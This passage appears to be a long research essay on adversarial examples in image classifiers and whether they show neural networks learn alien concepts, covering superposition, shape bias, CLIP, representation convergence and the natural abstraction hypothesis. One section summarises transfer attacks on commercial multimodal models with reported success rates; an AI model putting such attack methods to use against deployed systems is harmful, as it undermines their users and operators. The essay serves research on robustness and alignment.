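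For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and forced its ten classes through a layer with as few as two dimensions. Narrower layers made the network less robust, even after accounting for its lower accuracy, and made attacks transfer better. Because the researchers added this bottleneck themselves, the result is only weak evidence of how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of an ordinary classifier. They also found that a network can be vulnerable without superposition. A network that had learned to add numbers on a circular scale, like hours on a clock, kept its features at right angles and was still easy to attack.

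Superposition explains the relabelling experiments less well. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network learns from the wrong labels because the perturbations contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another, but they did not test this. If a perturbation towards "dog" consisted only of small amounts of wheels, grass and other features that happen to overlap with "dog" in one network, a new network would learn to look for wheels and grass, and would fail to recognise real dogs. At least part of the perturbation must therefore be a feature that real dogs have. The formula allows for this, since it also raises the evidence for the target class itself, but then the training succeeds because of that part and not because of the interference.

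### The case for features in alignment writing

In 2023, before most of this research on superposition, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper reviewed the dispute for readers interested in alignment. His short answer was that adversarial examples are "definitively" features, but his full conclusion was more guarded. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two views, though mostly on the side of features.

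Casper reviewed seven pieces of evidence and considered three inconclusive, namely the link between robustness and legible gradients, the accuracy that networks lose in adversarial training, and transfer. He wrote that attacks might transfer because networks share a flaw, as two students can leave the same lesson with the same misconception. He counted the relabelling experiments as strong evidence for features. He found weak support in a mathematical approximation of very wide networks, which identifies useful but uninterpretable features from the data without training any particular network. He thought even Nakkiran's result slightly favoured features, because the useless perturbations appeared only when the attack included an extra term. The figures from Crawford and colleagues now count against that inference, at least for CIFAR-10, where ordinary attacks produced mostly bugs at the smallest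 ε.

Casper's only evidence on superposition was the 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues, and he gave several reasons for doubt. The work showed a correlation, and a network that learns more features might be easier to attack simply because the attacker has more features to use. He also expected superposition to be worse in narrow layers, but other researchers had found that deep, narrow networks are more robust than shallow, wide ones of the same size and accuracy. He counted the evidence on superposition as moderate support for features.

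One reader was very surprised by that verdict. The reader argued that if two networks learn the same features with the same total number of neurons, there is no reason to expect more superposition in the narrower one. The reader added that superposition would explain why adversarial examples are so common and why they persist in larger models, and that they would still be bugs. Casper replied that if a narrow layer and a wide one carry the same amount of information about a picture, the narrow one has to hold more per neuron.

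The 2025 experiments strengthen the case that non-robust features arise from the network, because they varied the amount of superposition and observed the effect instead of relying on a correlation. But they used only small or specially altered networks, and explaining the relabelling results still requires some pattern that real photographs share.

Casper concluded that interpretability research, which studies how networks work internally, might never let people fully understand a non-robust network in terms of features that make intuitive sense to them. This would follow only if the predictive patterns were also hard to describe, which the relabelling experiments did not test. A fine detail of a cat's whiskers, for example, predicts the label and looks like noise when an attack adds it to a photograph of a truck, but someone who traced it back to the cat could describe it easily.

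## Different concepts or different senses and data

A network that detects details people miss may have sharper perception rather than different concepts. A reader raised this possibility under Krueger's post in April 2026, asking whether mistakes on adversarial inputs come from alien concepts or from differences in how people and machines process sensory input. The reader thought the answer mattered a good deal because a sensory difference might be fixable and seemed less likely to cause misbehaviour in very capable systems, whereas a mismatch in ontologies would be more serious and perhaps impossible to repair. Krueger replied that this was a good point and that he knew of no research on the question in that form.

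Training data raises a similar doubt, because a classifier trained only on a million labelled photographs may have poor concepts rather than alien ones.

If networks and people answer differently because their senses differ, giving a network the same limited view of a picture as a person should make its answers more human, with no new training. If the difference comes from their data, training the network on richer data should have the same effect. If it comes from their concepts, it should remain after both changes.

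### Giving a network human eyesight

An experiment published two months before Krueger's reply comes close to testing the senses directly. The human eye blurs the light that reaches the retina, and later stages of vision weaken fine detail further, especially in a brief glimpse. A network gets every pixel at full strength. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred pictures before giving them to trained classifiers, then compared the classifiers' answers with those of people who had seen the sharp versions for 200 milliseconds. The pictures belonged to 16 everyday categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle", and most were distorted, for example by added noise.

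One of their measures, shape bias, uses pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. It is the share of answers that follow the shape, out of all the answers that follow either the shape or the texture. The other measure, error consistency, shows whether a model and a person get the same pictures wrong:

κ = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

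A person and a model agree on a picture here when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each gets 70% of the pictures right. By chance, they would both be right on 49% and both be wrong on 9%, so they would agree on 58%. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.43. The average κ between two people on this benchmark is also about 0.43.

| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
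|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| CLIP model, sharp pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP model, pictures shrunk to 64 pixels across | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP model, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |

Other researchers had adapted Imagen, an image generator, to classify pictures, and had suggested that its answers might be so humanlike because it had learned to generate pictures. But Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it. When Wolff and colleagues shrank the pictures given to the CLIP model to the same size, its error consistency rose above Imagen's.

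The blur that worked best closely matched the loss of fine detail in human vision at 200 milliseconds. A filter based on measurements of human contrast sensitivity gave an error consistency of 0.365, about the same as the best blur.

Blurring the pictures did not change the CLIP model itself, so the model must already have been able to recognise things by shape as people do. When the pictures were sharp, it could also use fine texture, and often used that instead. For these categories at least, much of the difference between the model and people came from the visual detail they received. However, the test included no adversarial attacks, and an attacker who knew about the blur could look for a coarser perturbation that survives it. People also saw each picture only briefly, and with more time they would have seen more detail and made fewer mistakes. Shape bias is also a crude measure, because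 it ignores answers that match neither shape nor texture. A model could score highly by identifying a few pictures by shape and giving unrelated answers for the rest.

The blur also lowered the model's accuracy by six points, so the detail it removed had been useful. Wolff and colleagues think this trade-off is fundamental, because a machine that is more accurate than people has to use features that people do not use.

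### Artefacts and the Doppler shift

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) objected that researchers had considered only two possibilities for what these extra features are, real signal and random noise. He proposed a third, the artefact, which is a regular pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. An artefact misleads people only until they understand its source. The published version of the paper uses the Doppler effect as an example. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a naive listener may conclude that the horn itself has changed. Someone who knows the cause can use the shift to work out speeds, as weather forecasters do.

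Buckner also gives a personal example. On a favourite cycling route in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably triggered a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of vision. He had no such auras anywhere else in the country, so he could infer from an aura, with perfect accuracy, that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day. The aura would count as a useful feature under the 2019 definition. Yet it was not a property of the forest, and having it did not give him an unusual concept of forests.

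Some non-robust features may be like this, but Buckner warns against assuming that they all are. Many birds, and a few people, have four kinds of colour receptor instead of the usual three, and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain to everyone else. The contrasts are real and may explain why a mating display works. Buckner wants researchers to sort predictive features that people cannot make out into artefacts and real patterns that only a non-human process can detect. He treats "non-robust" as meaning inscrutable to people, which is more than the 2019 definition requires. Whether a feature counts as an artefact may depend on the purpose. A distortion that helps a doctor find the timing of a heartbeat could be a dangerous error when setting the voltage of a pacemaker.

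To tell the two apart, he suggests triangulation, a method from sociology. Researchers apply several very different methods to the same data and trust a pattern more if all of them find it. By this standard, the evidence on photographs is mixed. The patterns carry over between network designs, but Li and colleagues found that networks trained without labels used them much less.

Neither of Buckner's possibilities is yet an alien concept. An artefact shows how an instrument works. A hidden colour is a difference in senses, and an ornithologist with a suitable camera can measure it and reason about it like any other fact about birds. Buckner's example from biology is a better candidate. AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 proteins the first time it entered the field's main competition. Buckner speculates that such networks rely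 on patterns that are spread along the whole protein chain and are too complicated for people to follow. If he is right, scientists would have the same data as the network and still not grasp the patterns, so a difference in senses would not explain their failure.

He connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so past observations fit both words equally well, but the words imply different colours for emeralds found after that date. W. V. Quine answered that people favour "green" because evolution shaped them to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Networks have a different history, and a pattern that fits every photograph they were trained on may be unreliable for other kinds of image, as Mouton and colleagues found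 with blurred or noisy medical images.

### Shah and Wentworth on richer data

In 2019, Rohin Shah and John Wentworth argued about the role of data in the comments on a post about the fragility of human values. The fragility argument holds that if an AI's description of what is good is even slightly wrong, the result could be a disaster. Wentworth pointed out that "slightly" assumes a measure of distance. Two ideas that seem close to a person may be far apart in a network's representation of the world, and nobody knows how to write the human measure down. Shah replied that machine learning seems very good at learning such measures. He noted that simple hand-written rules for vision or speech would also be fragile, yet trained networks do those tasks well.

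Shah raised adversarial examples as the obvious objection. In his view, image data sets are not rich enough for a network to learn the concepts people want it to. The concepts it does learn are predictive, "just not about things we care about". Another participant asked what a rich enough data set would contain. Shah described more images in more conditions, together with touch and perhaps sound, and an agent that could act on the world and observe what happened. Such an agent would not be fooled by one object partly hiding another, or by a picture of a baseball on top of a picture of the ocean. He predicted that vision models trained on richer data would have approximately the human concept of a tree, though presumably not of a Christmas tree.

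Wentworth thought Shah had just described the problem. He was sure networks would become very good at "understanding" images well enough to predict motion or fill in hidden pixels, but he distinguished this from understanding them as people do. He wanted networks to consider two things similar if a person does, and the reverse. Otherwise, two outcomes that look nearly the same to an AI could differ disastrously for people. He also asked how anyone could check that a network had the human concept of a tree, even if it did. The check would have to work in unfamiliar situations and when an AI was optimising for what it measured, which tends to make a measure unreliable.

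Shah said he was only predicting what would happen, not claiming that anyone could verify it. Wentworth considered an unverifiable result useless for safety. Another participant objected that what matters is whether the world is saved, not whether anyone verified it beforehand. Wentworth responded with the example of an engineer building the world's largest bridge. Records of millions of earlier bridges may be comforting, but using them to predict how an unprecedented structure will behave involves too much guesswork, so the engineer will insist on simulations. Shah still considered the empirical question important because the answer affects which research people should do first.

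Wentworth agreed with Shah that a model with richer training would have a tree concept that people would judge similar to their own, but he did not expect the same for values. He argued that values depend on what would happen in situations that never arise. He also argued that trees are a cluster of physical arrangements that is useful for predicting what happens next, whereas a system could predict the world well without ever treating anything in it as an agent that wants things. Finally, he noted that people agree about what a tree is but disagree about values and even about what values are. Shah had not claimed that rich sensory data would teach a network human values. He hoped for systems that try to help people, as a personal assistant might, without first working out what those people value. Wentworth doubted that this avoided the difficulty, since "helping" also depends on notions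 such as wanting.

This exchange weakens the inference from non-robust features to alien concepts, because neither man thought that the failures of image classifiers showed how a well-trained network must represent a tree. But Wentworth's standard is hard to meet. Even robust models failed it on the artificial pictures that pairs of them labelled differently.

### Shape and texture in larger models

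Since 2019, researchers have trained vision models on far more pictures, though mostly without the touch and interaction that Shah had in mind. An early sign that networks processed images differently from people was that they relied more on texture than on shape. Most models at the time had a shape bias of only 20–30%, so they usually classified an aeroplane covered in elephant skin as an elephant. ViT-22B, described in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), was trained on about four billion images, and its best version had a shape bias of 87%, compared with 96% for people.

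Readers of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* disagreed about what this result meant. One argued that networks rely too much on fine detail, and another replied that this was no longer true at scale. The first wondered whether scale itself had solved the problem, or whether researchers had used a benchmark to deliberately correct it as they made their models larger. The second said that people had predicted the effect of scale long before anyone could afford to test it, and compared the training data with what a person sees in childhood. Someone who saw 60 frames a second for 12 hours a day would see nearly 9.5 billion frames in ten years.

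Later experiments show that neither a huge model nor a huge data set is necessary. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to the age of 25 and applied the same limits to a network's training pictures. Newborns see a blurred, faint and nearly colourless world that becomes sharper over the years, so the training pictures started that way and gradually became clearer. All the test pictures were sharp.

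A ResNet-50 trained on only 280,000 pictures reached a shape bias of 94%, with some loss of accuracy, compared with 32% for the same kind of network trained on sharp pictures throughout. Another setting reached 73% with about the same accuracy as ordinary training. On a larger set of 1.5 million pictures, that setting gave a shape bias of 70% and slightly better accuracy than ordinary training. Networks that got the same limits in a random order chose by shape less often. Limited contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone.

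Lu and colleagues also tested networks on pictures of scenes whose elements together form a shape that people spot easily. Their best network named the shape in 36% of pictures, and an ordinary ResNet-50 did so in 9%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two large models that take in both text and images, scored 15% and 21%, even though the researchers had told them to look for a shape. These models had trained on much more data but had evidently not learned to combine the elements of a scene into a shape.

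Shah was right that the training data matter, but the kind of data can matter more than the amount. The texture bias seen in earlier networks was weak evidence of alien concepts if a small network can lose most of it through training that more closely resembles human experience.

A model's shape bias can improve without the model becoming more human in other ways. ViT-22B's shape bias is 27 points higher than the CLIP model's, but its error consistency is only 0.26, slightly below the CLIP model's 0.28 on sharp pictures. This is partly because ViT-22B is more accurate than people on these distorted pictures (80% against 72%), so it cannot make all the mistakes they make.

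Adversarial attacks reveal a similar split. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) examined how models' vulnerability to them had changed over a decade of progress on ImageNet. The researchers tested 283 models on 1,000 photographs, looking for the smallest perturbation that would change each model's answer. They then compared the location of each perturbation with maps of the parts that people had marked as important for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels.

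More accurate models generally took larger perturbations to fool (a correlation of 0.70). The most accurate one withstood perturbations about as large as adversarially trained networks did, and it labelled ordinary photographs far better. But the perturbations that fooled more accurate models also matched the human maps less well (a correlation of −0.53). The average match was 0.38 for a model with 79% accuracy and −0.15 for the most accurate model, at nearly 90%, so the attack on that model tended to avoid the parts people look at.

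By these measures, models were getting closer to humans in how hard they were to fool, but the parts of a picture that could fool them were matching the human maps less well. Accuracy may not fully explain this trend, because some of it may come from a change in design. Vision transformers, a newer design based on self-attention, withstood larger perturbations than convolutional networks but matched the human maps less well.

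The trend is not inevitable either. Linsley and colleagues trained 14 networks with an extra loss term that penalised them when their gradients differed from the human maps. These networks withstood larger perturbations than before, and successful attacks changed the parts of the image that people use. In an image of a monkey, for example, the attack distorted the face and left the surroundings alone. The extra term supplied information about where people look, which the labels lacked, and brought the networks' cues closer to human ones without the loss of accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

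### Attacks on models that connect pictures with words

A classifier with ten labels gives little evidence of what concept its "dog" label stands for. CLIP offers a better test because it accepts any description. It converts pictures and text into lists of numbers, then chooses the text whose list best matches the picture's. In January 2021, a week after OpenAI released CLIP, Stanislav Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* reported that the model labelled 87% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly without training on that data set, but that fewer than 100 small steps along the gradient were typically enough to turn one label into another.

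Fort then tested the same altered pictures with new labels. When he had perturbed a picture of a cat until CLIP labelled it "dog", and the new labels were "kitty", "hound" and "automobile", CLIP classified it as "hound". CLIP also classified an aeroplane perturbed towards "frog" as "toad". The effect was weaker with vague descriptions but did not disappear. One aeroplane perturbed towards "deer" matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", while the original photograph matched "vehicle that flies in the air".

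Fort concluded that the altered picture matches the model's broad concept of a dog, and that the attack does not depend on a quirk of one label. He gave examples but no success rates. Some of the effect is also expected, because CLIP's training on captions gives "dog" and "hound" similar lists of numbers, so a picture that moves towards one will usually move towards the other.

That explanation still counts against the simple claim that networks learn alien concepts. CLIP connects dogs with hounds and deer with antlers, as people do, and the attack doesn't change those connections. The error occurs in the step from the pixels to the concept, much as a person who knows what dogs are might mistake a coat on a chair for one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan later attacked CLIP at many resolutions and obtained recognisable images, including one aimed at a caption about the University of Cambridge. These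 images fit this reading.

However, these results do not show that CLIP's concept of a dog includes the same things as a person's. If a concept is partly defined by what belongs in it, a model that classifies an obvious cat as a dog has the boundary in the wrong place. One can call this either a mistake about a shared concept or a slightly different concept. It looks more like a mistake if other evidence available to the model, such as a closer look or a sound, would correct its classification, but CLIP can neither look closer nor listen.

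Krueger's reader had also asked whether anyone had studied such attacks on leading multimodal models, apart from hiding written instructions in a picture. Several groups have. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports tests from May 2026 on commercial models whose internals the attackers could not inspect. They made their perturbations on other models and relied on transfer. Attacks designed to produce a particular wrong answer succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on the newer Claude 4.7.

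In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), attackers altered both a picture and its caption, then asked models whether the two still matched. The small versions of GPT-5 resisted these attacks better than those of the older GPT-4.1. Because the captions changed too, the improvement may come as much from reading as from vision. By September, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) was again reporting attacks that transfer well to frontier models. It argues that earlier attacks transferred poorly because they copied only the final layer of the model used to make them, and so fitted that model's peculiarities.

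Training on vastly more pictures and text has therefore not removed the weakness. But Shah's prediction was about concepts, and the renamed labels suggest that an attack can succeed against a model whose concepts are close to human ones. Attack success rates do not measure how close the concepts are, so to test the prediction on these models, researchers would need to check whether the models, when not under attack, group things the way people do.

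## What the findings say about natural abstractions

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis implies that capable models should group most things as people do. It starts from a definition of abstraction. A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but an engineer who wants to know how it will move the rest of a machine needs only its angle of rotation. An abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, is a summary like this angle. It keeps the information about a thing that matters to things far from it, in space or in time, and drops the rest. If X is the full state of the gear, f(X) the summary and Y something far away, then

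P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X))

Knowing every detail of the gear would hardly improve a prediction of Y compared with knowing only the angle. The same summary also has to work for many different Ys. For example, an astronomer who treats a star as a point with a mass can predict the paths of all its planets.

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the post that introduced his research project, Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims:

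- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself can hold the information that is relevant far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds and learning systems arrive at approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth thinks something like this must be true fairly often, because science could not otherwise work as it does.

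John Maxwell distinguished a "unique" version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which there is one definitive set of abstractions for people and AIs to converge on, from a "useful" version, in which the set of workable abstractions is limited. If that set is small enough, an AI that learns many abstractions will probably learn some that match ours. Polynesian sailors navigated with concepts that a modern sailor would struggle to follow. This counts against the unique version, but both kinds of sailor may have drawn on the same limited set of abstractions that work for navigating at sea. Likewise, the useful version could still be true if an image classifier used an abstraction that people don't.

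Whether a non-robust feature is a natural abstraction depends on what it helps to predict besides the label. In the example with a hundred faint numbers, the log-odds of the label given those numbers are exactly 60 times their average, so the average contains all their information about the label. By the formula above, it is a perfect abstraction when Y is the label. The visible shape of a dog also helps to predict other things, such as how the animal will look from the other side and whether it is about to bark. Nobody has shown that the faint patterns in photographs predict such varied things, and Li and colleagues found that networks trained without labels made little use of them.

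### McDougall's defence of the hypothesis

In a 2021 essay on the evidence for and against the natural abstraction hypothesis, Callum McDougall asked whether the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues refute it. The experiments seem to count against it, because networks of several designs learned the same predictive patterns, which people do not use. Ilyas and colleagues described adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, which suggests that there is no special reason to consider human concepts natural.

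McDougall replied with a geometric model from the end of their paper, in which each class is a cloud of points. Suppose the centres of two classes are 2 apart in a direction people can see, where each class has a standard deviation of 1. In a direction people cannot see, the centres are 0.2 apart, but the standard deviation is only 0.03. The best straight boundary between the classes relies almost entirely on the hidden direction. It classifies more than 99.9% of points correctly, but it passes within 0.11 of each centre, so a small change moves a typical point across it. Adversarial training turns the boundary closer to a right angle with the line joining the centres. At exactly a right angle, it would be about 1 away from each centre and would classify 84% of points correctly.

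McDougall's interpretation is that the shape of the data leads a standard model to miss the direction in which the classes differ for people. He called this an example of the "valley of confused abstractions". The phrase comes from a curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post in which Evan Hubinger gave his own interpretation of the views of Olah, an interpretability researcher. The curve shows how easy models are to understand as they become stronger. It starts high, with simple models such as a straight line fitted to data, then drops into the valley, where models are too weak to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. The curve rises to a peak as the models' concepts approach human ones, then falls again beyond human level as the concepts become alien.

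The valley does not fit the geometric model very well. A weak model in the valley lacks the capacity for a better concept, but in the example the standard boundary is already the better predictor. Training a stronger model on the same data for the same purpose would still favor that boundary. McDougall acknowledged that the cause was the data, not a weakness in the classifier. But then the remedy is different data or a different training goal, and moving along the curve would not help.

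He largely accepted this too. He strongly agreed with Ilyas and colleagues that models will be robust and interpretable only if people build human priors (assumptions about what matters) into training. He thought more data of the same kind would not be enough, because countless human concepts do not appear in it. He suggested rewarding models during training for being interpretable, but warned that if the hypothesis is false, this might only teach them to fool whatever measures interpretability.

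If a network learns human concepts only when people build human assumptions into it, the world alone was not enough to produce them. That is awkward for a hypothesis about convergence, though how awkward depends on how specifically human the assumptions have to be. Kaur and colleagues got legible gradients using random noise, which contains no information about people, so at least part of what makes robust models seem human may come from a general preference for stable features.

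The defence is also hard to test. McDougall used the valley to explain both the bias towards texture and single neurons that respond to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and spiders' legs. A strange concept can be explained by saying that a weak model is in the valley or that a strong one has passed the peak. Unless someone says in advance where a model is on the curve, no result can count against the defence.

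McDougall made one falsifiable prediction, that models trained on video would rely more on shape than models trained on still images. For still images, later results are mixed. Larger models did rely more on shape, as the curve suggests, but so did the small network that Lu and colleagues trained, so strength may not have been the cause. In tests by Linsley and colleagues, attacks on the most accurate models overlapped less with the parts of the image that people look at. Those models still make mistakes a child would not, so it would be strange if they had already passed the curve's peak, as a defender could argue. A later post, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, raises doubts about whether the curve applies to language models.

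### Agreement among networks

The transfer of attacks between networks shows that separate systems converge, but in these experiments the networks converge on patterns that people miss. This transfer is sometimes taken as support for natural abstractions. However, Wentworth's hypothesis requires that networks converge with people as well as with each other, and evidence of one kind of convergence is not automatically evidence of the other.

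The agreement may also come more from the networks than from the world. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) measured how alike 69 image classifiers are by how well attacks made for one worked on another. Changing a network's architecture affected the similarity more than changing its starting weights or training settings did. If the patterns were simply the best summaries of photographs, architecture should matter less. A comment on Wentworth's post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives a possible reason. Networks seem to have a weaker tendency than human vision to treat nearly identical inputs alike, which is a bias of the learner and leaves room for adversarial examples.

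Robust models are a more promising case. Jones and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, argued that the usual measures exaggerate how similar networks are. In ordinary photographs, a dog's ears and fur appear together, so a network that detects ears and one that detects fur will both represent all the dogs as similar to one another. To tell such networks apart, they used representation inversion to put the features that the first network uses for a dog into a photograph of something else. If the altered picture has a dog's ears but not its fur, a second network that relies on fur will not represent it as a dog.

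By this stricter test, networks of different architectures were much less alike than researchers had believed, but they became more alike as they became more robust. According to Haydn Jones's own account, *A better index of similarity*, making one architecture more robust made it more similar to every other architecture, even those that weren't robust. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) measures whether two networks ignore the same changes to a picture, and finds that adversarial training makes even different architectures similar in this respect on CIFAR-10.

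Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with four measures of similarity and three data sets. On inverted pictures, robust models were more alike in every data set. On ordinary photographs, the trend was clear for ImageNet but not for CIFAR-10 or a smaller version of ImageNet. Yet the more robust the models were, the less often they gave a photograph the same label. Most of this disagreement seemed to arise in the last layer, which turns a representation into a label. When the researchers replaced that layer in the robust ImageNet models with a newly trained one, the models agreed with each other more often than the original robust models or standard models did.

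Robust models seem to develop similar features but divide them into categories differently. This is only half of what the natural abstraction hypothesis requires, because a concept such as "dog" includes a judgement about what counts as a dog. This pattern also fits the earlier finding that robust models can disagree completely about strange pictures. The features may be similar partly because every robust model learns to ignore the same changes to an image, which researchers chose to suit human eyesight.

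### Models of pictures and models of text

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made a broader claim about convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality, which they likened to Plato's ideal reality behind what people perceive. They argued that larger models trained on more tasks have fewer ways to succeed at all of them, and so end up with similar representations.

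Researchers compared models that see only pictures with models that read only text, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture and its caption, they listed the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most like that picture, and the ten other captions that the language model represents most like that caption. The score is the average fraction of picture-caption pairs that the two lists share. Better language models scored higher, and in a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the more capable ones had more similar representations.

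The highest score between pictures and text was 0.16, or 1.6 matches out of ten. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences. They also noted that their mathematical argument requires every kind of data to contain the same information, but a caption can't fully convey a solar eclipse, nor can a photograph state a belief in free speech. They added that a system built for one narrow purpose might use shortcuts and never converge, and that researchers often try to make AI resemble people, which could produce convergence on human concepts even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

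Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) re-examined these results in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and found that some common similarity scores rise with a model's size even when there is no real similarity. Wider networks produce more similarity by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions among the pictures and measured how much similarity remained. For linear CKA, a measure of overall geometry, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For a measure of shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which things are close to each other but not on the distances.

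Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, objected that with only 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing better is available. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a car with another car seen from the same angle, while a language model matches it with a car of the same make. When they searched among 15 million pairs, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead, the agreement between pictures and text held steady. Image and text models therefore share broad categories but arrange the members of a category differently. Koepke and colleagues compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own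 perceptual world, or Umwelt.

Other researchers disagree about how much convergence remains. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, though it notes that results vary by measure. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 on CKA, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so some of the similarity must come from their shared design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the measured agreement may partly reflect spurious correlations, and that researchers should look at how a model uses a representation in its tasks. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that relations between items converge more than distances do.

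Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, traced much of the conflict to the measures. Two models can give items the same neighbours but different distances, so studies that measure different relations can both be right. They also found that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can remove a real trend when it is applied to the best match among many layers. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. They consider convergence in overall geometry an open question.

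Agreement on broad categories without agreement on detail is compatible with natural abstractions. An abstraction is supposed to drop details, and Wentworth never said that two minds must arrange all cars in the same order. But the shared categories could also come from the training data, since people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, and both kinds of model learned from the result. The comparison also shows little about non-robust features, because people don't write captions about patterns they can't see. Two vision models could share any number of alien concepts without affecting their agreement with a language model.

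### Different senses and different goals

Alfred Harwood thinks systems converge on the same abstractions almost entirely because the systems are alike. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, he imagines two systems with the same goals that explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. The first will probably form the concept "blue" and the second will not. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis would hardly call this a refutation, so they must be assuming that the systems have similar senses.

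Harwood argues that proponents of the natural abstraction hypothesis must also assume similar environments, similar constraints (such as limited memory) and similar goals. To show why goals matter, he describes two programs that can turn the squares of a small grid black or white. One gets points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, so it benefits from the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". The other gets points for a white rim and a black centre, so it doesn't benefit from those concepts. Harwood says that with all four conditions added, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

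Wentworth replied that only the environment has to be much the same, and that systems with different senses should still converge if they are capable enough. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but found both concepts useful once their science had advanced. He also said that a typical way to falsify the hypothesis would be to find generally capable systems with different goals or constraints that failed to converge. He holds that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions and that weaker systems use only some of them.

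On this account, standard classifiers are weak evidence against the hypothesis, since they are narrow systems and may use different natural abstractions from people. But the account also suggests a way to test whether the patterns they find are natural. If a non-robust feature is natural in the way infrared is, people with suitable instruments should eventually find it useful for something other than predicting a classifier's labels. So far, nobody has shown such a use for non-robust features in photographs.

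*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, offers a more modest alternative. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because both had to swim fast. Similarly, different learners may reach the same abstraction under similar pressures and diverge when the architecture or training changes. This fits the evidence on images better than Wentworth's version or Harwood's. Networks with different architectures share patterns, but less so as the architectures become less alike, and robust training changes which patterns they share.

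How far these findings extend beyond images depends on the kind of concept. In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo argues that concepts of perceptible things, such as dogs and chairs, are unlikely to become alien as AI advances. A weak system may identify dogs in a confused way, but once a system can identify them reliably, there may be no better way to do it than by the features people use. By contrast, people have replaced their theoretical concepts of basic physics several times since the ancient Greeks, while keeping much the same concept of a dog. Del Rivo therefore expects an AI more capable than people to invent unfamiliar physics and mathematics, as well as specialised concepts for fields that people have not yet thought about, much as the inventors of chess needed the concept of a pawn.

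The experiments with photographs challenge the part of Del Rivo's argument about perception, because they show that the features people use are not always the best ones. But his conclusion can still hold, since better cues for the same animals do not make a new category. His argument also limits what adversarial examples can prove, because they come mostly from perception, where he expects lasting differences to be smallest. They provide almost no evidence about theoretical concepts, where he expects the largest differences.

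### A concept that a Go program missed

A failure in the board game Go tests the hypothesis in a case where humans and the program get the same information from the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and even beginners learn to count these points, called liberties. KataGo, a program much stronger than any human player, lost to people who exploited its handling of large groups that form a ring. They surrounded such a group and captured it, and KataGo seemed not to detect the danger, which any competent player could see.

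One participant in an online discussion of natural abstractions called KataGo's exploitable weakness a big strike against the hypothesis. If natural abstractions are discrete, a learner that gets close to one should end up learning it exactly. KataGo instead appeared to have learned a concept that matches liberties almost everywhere in normal play but differs just enough for an opponent to exploit.

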